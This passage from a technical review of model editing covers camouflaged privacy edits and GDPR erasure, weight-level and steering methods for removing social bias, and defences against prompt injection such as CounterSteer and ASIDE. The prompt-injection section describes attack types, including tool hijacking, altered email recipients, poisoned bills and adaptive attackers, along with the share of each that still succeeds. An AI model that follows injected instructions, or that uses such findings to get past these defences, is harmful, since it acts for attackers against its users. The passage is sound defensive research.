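ΔW′ = [[−1, 0], [−1, 0]]

The output for (1, 1) is still (0, 0), as the edit requires, and the rows of ΔW′·C point along (1, 0). However, this changes the decoy's output more than the plain ROME edit did. The decoy's output was (1, −1) in the original model and (1.6, −0.4) after the plain ROME edit, and it is now (0, −2).

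The same drawback appears in real models. A coefficient α controls how much of the decoys the edit mixes in. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the true subjects had an average rank of 51 in a list of about 2,000 candidates, an almost perfect result for the attacker. With α = 5, the average rank was 394, and the edits worked as well as before. However, the model's recall of true facts about the decoys fell from 51% to 36%, and with AlphaEdit it fell from 52% to 22%.

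The protection is also partial. If the attacker learned nothing, the average rank would be about 1,000, so a rank of 394 still narrows the search considerably. Raising α to 7 increased the rank to 634 for MEMIT and 614 for AlphaEdit, but only 46% of the AlphaEdit edits worked, down from 94% without camouflage. Sun and colleagues prove that nobody can detect the camouflage from the structure of the weight change without further information about R. They do not establish how the damage to decoys builds up over many rounds of edits.

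A developer who used real people as decoys would be protecting some people's privacy by making the model less accurate about others.

### What European data protection law asks for

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" if, for example, an organisation has processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The article doesn't define what erasure means for information stored in a model's weights.

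In *Opinion 28/2024*, from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, says that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that of extracting someone's data directly from the model, and that of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

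In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data, because that depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the individuals. The case concerned comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, not a language model.

Neither document specifies how thoroughly a developer must edit a model after an erasure request. If regulators apply the Board's test for anonymity, though, meeting the output standard on ordinary questions won't be enough, because attackers can reasonably be expected to try memorised passages and unusual prompts. The Board's test is less demanding than the strict form of the recovery standard, and how much it requires depends on how the developer distributes the model. If the model runs on a company's own servers, attackers are likely to rely mostly on queries. If the weights are downloadable,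 they are also likely to train the model further and compare versions.

By that test, the exposure remaining after DEPN would be hard to call insignificant. PME comes much closer to insignificant exposure when attackers query the model, but its results don't cover attacks on the weights.

An edit also doesn't change the training data or copies of the earlier weights that people have already downloaded. The developer may also have to delete the passage from the training data, but has to make the edit first because PME needs the passage to compute it.

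## Removing social bias

Removing social bias means stopping a model's knowledge of gender, race and religion from influencing its answers to questions where that knowledge is irrelevant, while leaving the knowledge in place.

In the sentence "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she needed help", "she" refers to the surgeon. A model that links "she" to "nurse" by stereotype gets this wrong, although models do need gender to interpret other pronouns. Similarly, a model should consider pregnancy when a young woman reports abdominal pain, but her sex shouldn't affect how seriously it takes the pain.

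Deciding what to remove is harder when an association reflects true statistics about occupations. Most nurses are women, and a model should answer accurately when asked about this. Whether it should also write "she" about an unspecified nurse is a value judgement, and treating both pronouns equally reduces predictive accuracy. Suppose 90% of such sentences in ordinary text use "she" and the rest use "he". A model that predicts those shares has an average loss of 0.47 bits at the pronoun, while a model that gives both words equal probability has a loss of 1 bit. This added loss follows directly from the developer's goal and is not a side effect of the edit.

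### The gender direction in word embeddings

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) traces the idea of bias as a direction to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main direction these differences share, and projected it out.

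Gonen and Goldberg replied in 2019 that the biased words still clustered together afterwards. For example, suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction, and the vectors are (−0.5, 0.8) for "nurse", (−0.4, 0.7) for "receptionist" and (0.5, −0.7) for "engineer". Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves "nurse" and "receptionist" close together and "engineer" far away, because the second coordinate also reflects the stereotype. Anyone who knows a word's cluster can still guess its stereotyped gender.

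Fitting LEACE to labels for stereotypically male and female jobs would remove this difference, though non-linear traces could survive. A gender direction defined by "he" and "she" may differ from the direction along which a model stores stereotypes about jobs.

### StereoSet and its faults

Most of the methods below use StereoSet, a set of test sentences from 2021, for both training and testing. Each example has a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. In half of the dataset, the options fill a blank in a sentence. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". In the other half, the options are whole sentences that follow a context sentence.

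There are three scores:

- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples where the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.
- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons where the model prefers a meaningful version to the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The combined score (ICAT) is LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

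Researchers define the LMS in different ways. Xu and colleagues compare each meaningful version with the unrelated one and average the results. Chand and colleagues count an example as a success if the model ranks either meaningful version above the unrelated one. By their formula, a model that ranks the three versions at random has an LMS of 67, not the 50 they give, because the unrelated version comes first only a third of the time. With an SS of 50, its ICAT is also 67. A coherent but biased model with an LMS of 95 and an SS of 65 has an ICAT of 66.5, so an edit could raise its score by making it rank the versions at random.

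The SS also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers one version. A model could very strongly prefer the stereotype in half the examples and the anti-stereotype in the rest, and still get a perfect 50. Chand and colleagues also acknowledge criticisms that the examples reflect the norms of modern English-speaking cultures, that some have faulty spelling or grammar, and that some of the "stereotypes" may be harmless or ambiguous.

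### BiasEdit: networks that write the edit

BiasEdit trains small editor networks to compute weight changes, an approach it takes from MEND. Given a batch of sentence pairs, it calculates the gradient of a debiasing loss for a few MLP output matrices. An editor network turns each gradient into a change to the corresponding matrix. Training updates the editor networks but not the language model's original weights.

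Let P be the original model's probabilities, P̃ the edited model's, and s, a and m the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated versions. The editors minimise

L = KL(P̃(s) ‖ P̃(a)) + KL(P̃(a) ‖ P̃(s)) + λ KL(P(m) ‖ P̃(m))

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are equal. The first two terms are the debiasing loss, which pushes the model to treat both versions alike. The last term is the retention loss, which keeps the model's treatment of the unrelated version unchanged.

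This formula does not keep the meaningful versions likely. If the edit makes s and a equally improbable, the debiasing loss is still zero, but the LMS falls. This may partly explain why BiasEdit lowered the LMS of Llama 3 8B by 10 to 13 points while moving the SS from 72.3 to 49.2 for gender, from 65.0 to 53.5 for race and from 60.9 to 51.1 for religion. Xu and colleagues describe the impact on language modelling as little to none, which is hard to reconcile with those drops. The retention loss does help a great deal. The LMS of GPT-2 medium fell by 2 to 9 points with it and by 52 to 62 points without it.

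BiasEdit also computes its edits from batches of test sentences, including their stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions, so the scores are weak evidence about sentences that the edit has not used. A separate test replaced the key words with synonyms, but it was more informative about StereoSet than about BiasEdit. Before any edit, the synonyms alone moved Llama's gender score from 72.3 to 45.4, so much of the preference that StereoSet detects seems to depend on the exact word. BiasEdit then brought Llama's score to 49.2, but it moved Mistral's from 48.2 to 58.2, further from the ideal.

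### DAMA's projections

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) introduces DAMA, which applies projections to MLP layers in the middle and upper part of a model. It borrows techniques from ROME to find the part of a layer's output that links a stereotyped prompt, such as one naming a profession, to gendered words. In LLaMA 7B, DAMA reduced gender bias for professions not used to build the edit and slightly raised perplexity. Training low-rank adapters came close to DAMA on several bias measures and did better on StereoSet.

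Applying DAMA to the last two layers made both bias and language modelling worse, because the MLPs there tend to counteract bias. BiasEdit, however, got its best results on Llama by editing the last two blocks. These findings are compatible because DAMA's projection can only remove what a layer contributes, which does harm when that contribution is useful, whereas BiasEdit's learned edits can add a correction.

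*Dual Debiasing* (2025) extends DAMA to protect legitimate knowledge about gender. It uses covariances to identify the signals associated with stereotypes and with factual gender, and modifies LEACE to erase the stereotypes while preserving factual gender. This is difficult when the two overlap. Suppose factual gender lies along (1, 0) and a stereotype along (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary projection that deletes the whole stereotype direction shortens the gender vector to 0.8 of its length. Deleting only the second coordinate leaves gender intact, but 0.6 of the stereotype remains. An oblique projection can delete one direction while holding another fixed. Here, the matrix [[1, −0.75], [0, 0]] sends the stereotype to zero and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. But it also turns (0, 1) into (−0.75, 0), so later layers would receive an unrelated feature along the second coordinate as a gender signal. This distortion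 grows as the stereotype direction gets closer to factual gender.

### BiasUnlearn: forgetting with a stopping rule

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents BiasUnlearn, a method that trains low-rank adapters to unlearn stereotypes using three losses. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes stereotyped sentences less likely, the ordinary training loss makes anti-stereotyped ones more likely, and a KL term keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's.

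The first two losses push the model in the same direction, so continued training would eventually reverse the bias. To prevent this, BiasUnlearn mixes some anti-stereotyped sentences into the set to be forgotten, which creates opposing gradients. It also swaps a category's two sets and trains in the other direction whenever the SS for that category drops below 50 on held-out data.

Liu and colleagues compared it with BiasEdit and with plain training on anti-stereotyped sentences. The table gives their overall StereoSet results.

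| Method | Mistral 7B: SS | Mistral 7B: change in LMS | Llama 3 8B: SS | Llama 3 8B: change in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | – | 67.7 | – |
| Training on anti-stereotypes | 47.6 | +1.7 | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| BiasEdit | 45.9 | −13.6 | 45.2 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | −1.4 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

The swapping rule uses the same score as the test, so an SS near 50 is partly a result of the method's design. Results on CrowS-Pairs, a separate dataset, are better evidence. BiasUnlearn lowered Mistral's religion score on that dataset from 69.5 to 51.4, while plain training on anti-stereotypes gave 71.4. Adapters trained on the base version of Llama 3 also worked on its instruction-tuned version, lowering its SS from 66.0 to 50.8 and its LMS by 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from pre-training and largely survives later fine-tuning.

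### BiasGym: planting a stereotype to find it

Stereotypes often appear only faintly in a model's text, which makes it hard to tell which components produce them. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the model to express a strong stereotype. It adds a new token for an invented country to the vocabulary and trains only that token's vectors, using 500 paragraphs that express a stereotype about the country's people, such as that they are always late.

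They then ask the model pairs of questions that differ only in whether they name the invented country or a real one. As with neurons, multiplying the output of attention head h by the unembedding gives its contribution to each token's score. The heads to remove are those with the largest difference:

Δh = (contribution to the biased answer) − (contribution to the unbiased answer)

Setting an attention head's output to zero removes its contribution for every input. A developer could make this change permanent by zeroing the head's part of the attention output matrix.

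A language model acting as judge rated the stereotypes in the resulting text from 0 to 3. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average fell from 1.34 to 0.38. However, that result also used a prompt asking the model to avoid stereotypes, which on its own achieved 0.62. Another experiment left out the prompt and compared 12 heads at a time:

| Heads set to zero | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
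| None | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Random | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| Found without the planted token | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| Found with the planted token | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

This experiment used only heads that one search found and the other missed, so it understates the full edit's effect. Even so, removing random heads achieved 30% to 77% of the reduction across the five models tested, and on Llama 3.1 8B the planted token didn't help. Removing the top 30 heads lowered MMLU scores by five points on Llama 3.2 3B, three on Llama 3.1 8B, and two or fewer on the other models. Islam and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a localised "bias circuit", but the effect of removing random heads suggests that a substantial part of the reduction has a less specific cause.

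### KnowBias: strengthening instead of deleting

A model can often recognise a statement as biased and still produce similar statements itself. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) propose KnowBias, a method that strengthens the neurons involved in this recognition rather than removing anything from the model.

KnowBias starts with 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills. For each question, it scores MLP neurons by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, much as DEPN scores privacy neurons. It keeps the neurons that score highly on enough questions, 384 of them in Llama 3.2 3B, and doubles their activations whenever the model runs. This makes KnowBias a form of steering, though doubling the neurons' output vectors would build a similar change into the weights.

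On Llama 3.2 3B, KnowBias raised the ICAT for gender on StereoSet's full-sentence half from 70.0 to 85.9, while BiasEdit reached 70.2. KnowBias also had the best average rank of eight methods across five bias tests and three models, but on Llama 3.1 8B its CrowS-Pairs scores for gender and religion moved slightly further from the ideal.

KnowBias does not remove bias by the standards set out earlier, because the stereotype stays in the model and a stronger signal counteracts it. One of its own examples also shows a problem with equal probability as a goal. The unedited model gives 84% to a man bringing food to a homeless shelter and 11% to the same man looking for a car to steal. With KnowBias, each gets 50%. This counts as debiasing because the two versions are now equally likely, but the model has become over four times as likely to choose the version about stealing a car. A developer who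 wants fewer harmful statements therefore needs a target other than equal probability.

### What debiasing costs in general ability

Pan and colleagues also measured how competing methods affected general ability. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, after a separate BiasEdit edit for each category.

| Model | Unedited | BiasEdit: gender | BiasEdit: race | BiasEdit: religion | KnowBias |
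|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.1% | 37.7% | 34.9% | 60.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 54.6% | 60.4% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.4% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 85.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.7% | 56.9% |

In BiasEdit's own tests, the losses were much smaller. For example, Llama 3 8B's score on another set of science questions fell from 80.8% to 78.9%. The two studies used different models and training data, and Pan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so it is unclear how much BiasEdit usually reduces performance. The small losses on Gemma don't show that BiasEdit is precise, because it barely changed that model's bias scores, with the gender ICAT going from 94.2 to 94.1.

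Task vectors have a similar problem. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led the work on BiasEdit, compared eight methods by the answers that models write. In one example, the model is told that a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and is asked who is productive. An answer counts as bias-free if it contradicts the stereotype or doesn't choose between them.

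Subtracting a task vector for biased answers raised the share of bias-free answers from 52.4% to 82.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.9% to 93.9% for a DeepSeek chat model. It made little difference to two reasoning models. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50%, so Llama's original score mostly reflects guessing when it should have declined to answer.

After the subtraction, Llama's accuracy on COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, fell from 94% to 60% and Mistral's fell from 95% to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Llama also lost 23 points on yes-or-no reading questions. But the researchers subtracted the whole vector (λ = 1), whereas Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength by testing on held-out data. A weaker subtraction might have kept much of the benefit with less damage.

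Prompting Llama to reason step by step and avoid bias, which changes no weights, matched the task vector on the short questions, at 82.8%, and beat it in longer conversations, at 94.4% to 80.6%. These results suggest that prompting is a more effective way to get less biased answers than a weight edit.

General tests do not measure whether a model still distinguishes between groups when the situation calls for it, so Pan and colleagues ran part of a benchmark that does, called Difference Awareness. On Llama 3.2 3B, one of its two scores fell from 24.1% to between 20.5% and 21.9% after BiasEdit, and rose to 32.7% with KnowBias. The drop supports the worry that training a model to treat paired sentences alike also weakens legitimate distinctions, but it is small, and BiasEdit had also harmed this model's general abilities.

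### The "No Free Lunch" experiments

Most debiasing studies measure only the category of bias they target. In November 2025, Chand and colleagues tested how targeting one category affects the others. They applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, targeting gender, profession, race or religion each time, and measured all four categories after each of the 160 interventions.

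Of the four techniques, only BiasEdit changes the weights. Another adds a prompt with an instruction to avoid a stereotype. The remaining two project a bias direction out of the activations, one at the second-to-last layer and the other at the last five layers.

The ICAT of the targeted category improved significantly in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%). In the other categories, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 evaluations. On average, interventions against profession bias lowered the ICAT for profession itself by 3.2 points, and those against race bias lowered it by the same amount.

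BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the targeted category in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for prompting, 42.5% for projection at five layers and 35% for projection at one. BiasEdit's results also varied the most by far. Any drop in the score counts as a success here, even if the score falls well below 50 or the model becomes incoherent, so BiasEdit can succeed often by this measure while seldom improving the ICAT.

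### Entanglement, small samples or weak methods

Chand and colleagues argue that the damage occurs because models learn gender, race, religion and profession as overlapping representations, so an edit to one disturbs the rest. As evidence, they cite religion, which had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when they targeted a different category.

Religion also has by far the smallest test set, with 78 examples, compared with 242 for gender, 827 for profession and 976 for race. Changing the result on one example moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points for religion but only 0.1 for race. Noise could therefore explain the large swings in both directions, as Chand and colleagues mention. It is a poor explanation for the losses on profession, however, because that test set is large.

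The techniques themselves may have caused these poor results. An intervention that changed the SS at random would lower it about half the time, and three of the four techniques lowered it less often than that. The two projections use a direction computed at the final layer but apply it at earlier layers, where the same feature may have a different direction. BiasEdit was designed for single sentences with a missing word, and its developers chose the best layers for each model. Chand and colleagues adapted it to full-sentence continuations and edited the second-to-last layer of every model. An intervention that only makes a model less coherent lowers the ICAT in every category, even if there is no special link between categories such as race and profession.

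The study had no control that could separate these explanations. If entanglement is the cause, removing a gender direction should disturb the model's treatment of religion more than removing a random direction of the same strength would.

Other experiments do suggest that the categories share representations, but the sharing often helps. When Pan and colleagues chose neurons using only questions about race, strengthening them raised the ICAT for gender from 70.0 to 85.5, slightly more than strengthening neurons chosen using questions about gender. In BiasFreeBench, DPO training on gender examples alone reduced other biases about as well as training on examples of all the biases. The edit against instructed sexism described earlier also made models less likely to lie when instructed to.

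Entanglement is therefore plausible, but damage to other categories isn't inevitable. BiasUnlearn trained on all four categories at once and brought each to within five points of 50 on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss of LMS. The 31.5% figure is best read as a failure rate for these four techniques when applied to one category at a time in fairly small models.

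## Removing susceptibility to prompt injection

To stop prompt injection, an edit has to keep the model from obeying text from one particular source while preserving its skills, because the assistant needs the same skills when its user gives the order. Such an edit is possible only if the model's activations differ between sources.

### What activations reveal about the source

At the embedding table they don't differ, because the model looks up the same vector for "forward" wherever the word occurs. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, build an impossibility argument on this fact. Suppose someone has to guess from an activation whether a token came from trusted or untrusted text, and both are equally common. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

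P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of activations. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For example, if the only information available is a reading that is high for 90% of trusted tokens and 20% of untrusted ones, TV is 0.7 and the best possible guess is wrong 15% of the time.

Pant and colleagues conclude that a model that processes both kinds of text through the same embeddings and attention cannot guarantee perfect protection unless something else keeps them separate. They compare the problem to buffer overflows, which let an attacker run data as code and took engineers decades of layered defences to contain.

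The theorem is weaker than this makes it sound. The overlap is certain for single-token embeddings, but it is an assumption for activations in later layers. The error rate, though above zero, may be tiny. The theorem rules out a model whose decisions about refusing or calling tools always stay the same when the encoding of untrusted text changes but its meaning doesn't. That property is not quite immunity to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would also have it.

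In practice, the later layers do contain information about a token's source. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts without telltale words or other shortcuts. In ordinary models, the probes became reliable after several layers. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* also used probes and found a distinct internal representation of whether a model is carrying out its original task or an injected instruction.

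### How CounterSteer finds its direction

CounterSteer, which Russinovich released in September 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can suppress a model's tendency to follow injected instructions using a single direction in its activations. It steers the activations while the model runs and does not edit the weights. Each model needs its own direction, which takes five steps to find.

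1. Write matched episodes with an instruction inside retrieved text. They vary the authority that the instruction claims, its voice, the action it requests, and whether the user has told the model to obey the text. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 24 samples gave 576 episodes.
2. Centre the activations within each matched group, then take the difference between the average over injected text that the model followed and the average over injected text that it resisted.
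3. Check that separate parts of the data give similar directions, and that the direction still distinguishes followed from resisted instructions at a level of claimed authority left out of the fit.
4. Test the direction on held-out attacks. Subtracting it must make the model follow fewer injections and adding it must make the model follow more, while the model keeps working on its legitimate tasks.
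5. Refit the direction on all the samples, then choose the layers and the strength.

The fourth step, the causal test, matters most. Adding the direction raised the share of injections that Llama 3.1 8B followed from 13.5% to 55.8%, and the share that GLM-4.5-Air followed from 62% to 83%. Four of the five models passed the test in both directions. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already followed every injection in this test, so its share could not rise. Random directions of the same size did not raise the share in any model. The third step was less reliable. GLM's direction had a similarity of about 0.32 between separate parts of the data, far below the guideline of 0.70, but it still passed the causal test.

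In use, the software changes the activation h of every tool-result token at a few layers, as the model reads the prompt:

h′ = |h| (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

Here d is the direction, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α is the strength. The rest of the formula restores h to its original length.

If d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, an injected token with the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), then (0, 5) after rescaling. An ordinary token in the same email might start at (0, 5), with no component along d to remove, but end up at about (−2.6, 4.3). This side effect occurs because CounterSteer doesn't detect which tokens are malicious, which also means an attacker has no detector to fool. CounterSteer never directly changes the user's tokens or the model's own output, but the changed tokens can affect either through attention if the user's tokens or the output come later.

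### Results on five models

Russinovich measured success in two ways. The first was a set of held-out single-turn tests that measured how often a model acted on an injection in a web page or a tool's log. The second was AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an agent using tools for jobs like banking and travel. It checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The experiments used a fixed set of 180 of AgentDojo's 629 combinations of task and attack. The last column gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, relative to the undefended model.

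| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeed | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% → 0–13.5% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% → 0–17.3% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% → 0–3.8% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% → 1.9% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 3.8% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss depends on a scoring correction that treats typographic spaces and dashes as plain ones. Without it, the model kept 85.2% of its utility. The Llama results are weaker evidence because that model completes only about a quarter of the AgentDojo tasks even without an attack. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 39.3% to 3.1% for gpt-oss and from 15.6% to 6.7% for GLM, but GLM kept only 78.8% of its utility.

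Task completion is also a fairly coarse measure. When Russinovich put general test questions inside a tool result, so that CounterSteer acted on them, gpt-oss did as well as before on mathematics, but its scores fell by 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points on following format instructions. Some of its summaries of harmless web pages also lost facts.

Much of this loss of utility seems to come from disturbing the activations at all, since two random directions of the same size lowered AgentDojo utility more than the fitted direction did. The protection seems to depend more on which direction is used. In one test, 2.6% of attacks succeeded with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random one, but the comparison used only six random directions and was not statistically significant (p = 0.125).

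### Changed arguments and delegated authority

CounterSteer works best against tool hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent call a tool for the attacker. It is less effective when the attacker changes an argument of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email the user wanted to send. Changed arguments accounted for 10 of the 11 attacks that still succeeded in the held-out tests of gpt-oss, and 13 of the 16 on Qwen3-30B.

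The two kinds of attack seem to take effect at different points. Linear probes on the injected text could barely predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's argument, scoring 0.527 against 0.5 for guessing. Probes at the point where the model wrote the argument scored between 0.82 and 0.90. In between, the model had quoted the injected sentence in its own reasoning and acted on the quotation. CounterSteer doesn't change tokens that the model writes itself. Steering those as well made little difference, as 4 of 65 attacks succeeded instead of 5. There could still be an earlier non-linear trace that these probes would miss.

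A user can also tell the agent to obey a document, for example by asking it to follow the instructions in a file or pay whatever an attached bill says. If an attacker has altered the document, the agent causes harm by doing what the user asked. Russinovich treats this as outside CounterSteer's scope. Such cases make up 36 of the 180 in the AgentDojo set, and they account for every attack that still succeeded against gpt-oss. In the remaining cases, the attack success rate fell from 39% to zero. Suppressing instructions can't help with a false line on a bill, because the line isn't an instruction. The developer needs a check outside the model on where the payment details came from.

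### Attackers who know about the defence

Russinovich also tested attackers who adapt to CounterSteer. AutoDojo, a program that rewrites its injections over six rounds against the live agent, succeeded on average in 67.3% of attempts on the undefended gpt-oss and 17.5% with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B the rate fell from 73.0% to 18.8%, but on Llama it fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Attackers who had the exact vector and could compute gradients through the defended model succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. Of 2,052 attacks replayed from a human red-teaming contest, 128 worked on the undefended model and none worked with CounterSteer.

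AutoDojo's search over different wordings confirmed the weakness to changed arguments, succeeding on 13 of 18 samples of that kind and on 3 of 18 tool hijacks. An attacker with more than AutoDojo's six rounds might do better. GLM and Gemma had no adaptive tests.

### What building CounterSteer into the weights would require

Projecting a direction out of the weights is equivalent to steering only if the steering acts at every layer and every token, as in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). CounterSteer changes only the tool-result tokens, so a developer can't convert it into a weight edit this way. Projecting its direction out everywhere would probably weaken the user's instructions too. The 15.2-point loss on format instructions inside a tool result gives a rough idea of how much.

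A selective edit would have to subtract βduᵀ from a matrix, as described earlier, with u chosen so that u·x is close to 1 when the matrix's input x comes from a tool-result token and close to 0 otherwise. If u·x averaged 0.2 at the user's tokens, the edit would apply to them at a fifth of its full strength on average. CounterSteer gets exact token labels from the software that runs the model, whereas u·x depends on activations, which an attacker can influence through the choice of words.

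Measurements on gpt-oss suggest that an edit acting in proportion to how much a token resembles tool output would tend to be weakest on the attacks that work. Russinovich used probes to score how much injected text resembled a user's message, and successful injections scored higher than unsuccessful ones at all 12 layers examined. On Qwen3-30B the resemblance didn't predict success, so the problem may vary between models.

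The rescaling step is another obstacle because no fixed matrix can apply this kind of correction to every input. The developer would have to omit that step and retest the edit's strength.

A developer could instead have the software mark each tool-result token, perhaps by adding a fixed vector to its embedding, and then edit the weights to respond to the mark. That would make u much easier to find. But anyone running the model would have to keep the marking code, so the edit would lose the advantage of needing only the downloaded weights.

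### ASIDE: separate embeddings for data

ASIDE, a method by Zverev and colleagues, marks data tokens by rotating their embeddings. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a 90-degree rotation. A token with the embedding (3, 1) in an instruction has the embedding (−1, 3) in data. The two embeddings are at right angles, while data tokens keep the same lengths and the same angles to one another. The software decides which tokens are instructions and which are data, so an attacker can't turn an email into an instruction by adding fake markers to it.

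The model then needs fine-tuning to learn to use the rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions of the same six models on the same examples, using special markers and a prompt to indicate which part was data.

One test places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and rewards a model for following it only in the first case. ASIDE scored between 12.3 and 44.1 points higher than the standard models and was about as useful. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave injected tokens their unrotated embeddings, and the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

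The results on attacks are more mixed. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the standard and ASIDE versions of each model, on the text part of the BIPIA benchmark and the out-of-distribution part of the StruQ benchmark.

| Model | BIPIA, text | StruQ, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% → 4.8% | 45.3% → 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% → 3.0% | 54.6% → 51.2% |
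| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% → 4.1% | 50.5% → 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% → 14.5% | 50.2% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% → 2.8% | 45.3% → 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 24.3% → 10.8% |

Zverev and colleagues report that ASIDE lowered the StruQ average from 45% to 36%, but almost all of the drop comes from Qwen3 and Mistral. The average for the other four models went from 50.2% to 49.4%. Scores for the standard version of Qwen3 also had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs.

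In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could identify data tokens with 100% accuracy straight after the embedding, but 47.3% of the StruQ attacks still succeeded. A model can therefore represent perfectly which text is data and still follow instructions in it. ASIDE gives the model better information about the source of a text, but it does not enforce the separation that Pant and colleagues call for, because data tokens go through the same attention as instructions.

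An older method, ISE, adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data tokens, much like the marking scheme suggested above for weight edits. Probes could detect this mark perfectly in the earliest layers, but in later layers their accuracy fell to about what it is for a standard model, and ISE hardly reduced successful attacks on average. A weight edit that relied on such a mark might therefore have to act in an early layer. ASIDE's tests covered only single exchanges, but an agent may switch between instructions and tool results dozens of times in one task.

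### DRIP and CachePrune

Some defences delete anything in the data that looks like an instruction, which loses information the user may need. A translation of an email that says "Please reply by Friday", for example, has to include that sentence. DRIP is designed to keep the meaning of such text while stopping the model from treating it as an instruction to follow. It trains an editing function that changes the representation of each instruction-like token in the data. The change can differ from token to token, whereas CounterSteer subtracts the same vector from all of them. The training also has to preserve the model's response to the real instruction and protect against attacks that weren't in the training data.

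CachePrune changes the stored context and leaves the model's weights the same. As a model processes a prompt, it saves each token's attention keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. CachePrune estimates which neurons in the cached data lead the model to treat that data as an instruction, and removes their contribution.

CachePrune's estimate relies on comparing a response that obeys the injection with one that ignores it, starting at the first token. On gpt-oss, Russinovich found no difference at that token, because the model reasons before it acts and its reasoning began the same way in both responses. They first differed 4 to 36 tokens later. CachePrune had no public code, so Russinovich tested a reimplementation, which may not match the original exactly.

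### Comparison with fine-tuning

SecAlign fine-tunes a model with DPO, the preference training described earlier, to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions. It changes the weights without identifying a representation to remove. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), which proposes adding a few optimised vectors to the prompt, describes defences applied while a model runs as much less effective than those that change its parameters.

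Russinovich trained a SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b and compared it with CachePrune and CounterSteer. The first two rows use the same held-out samples for all methods.

| Test on gpt-oss-20b | No defence | CachePrune | CounterSteer | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hijacks that succeed | 70.0% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Changed arguments that succeed | 64.7% | 39.7% | 4.5% | 0% |
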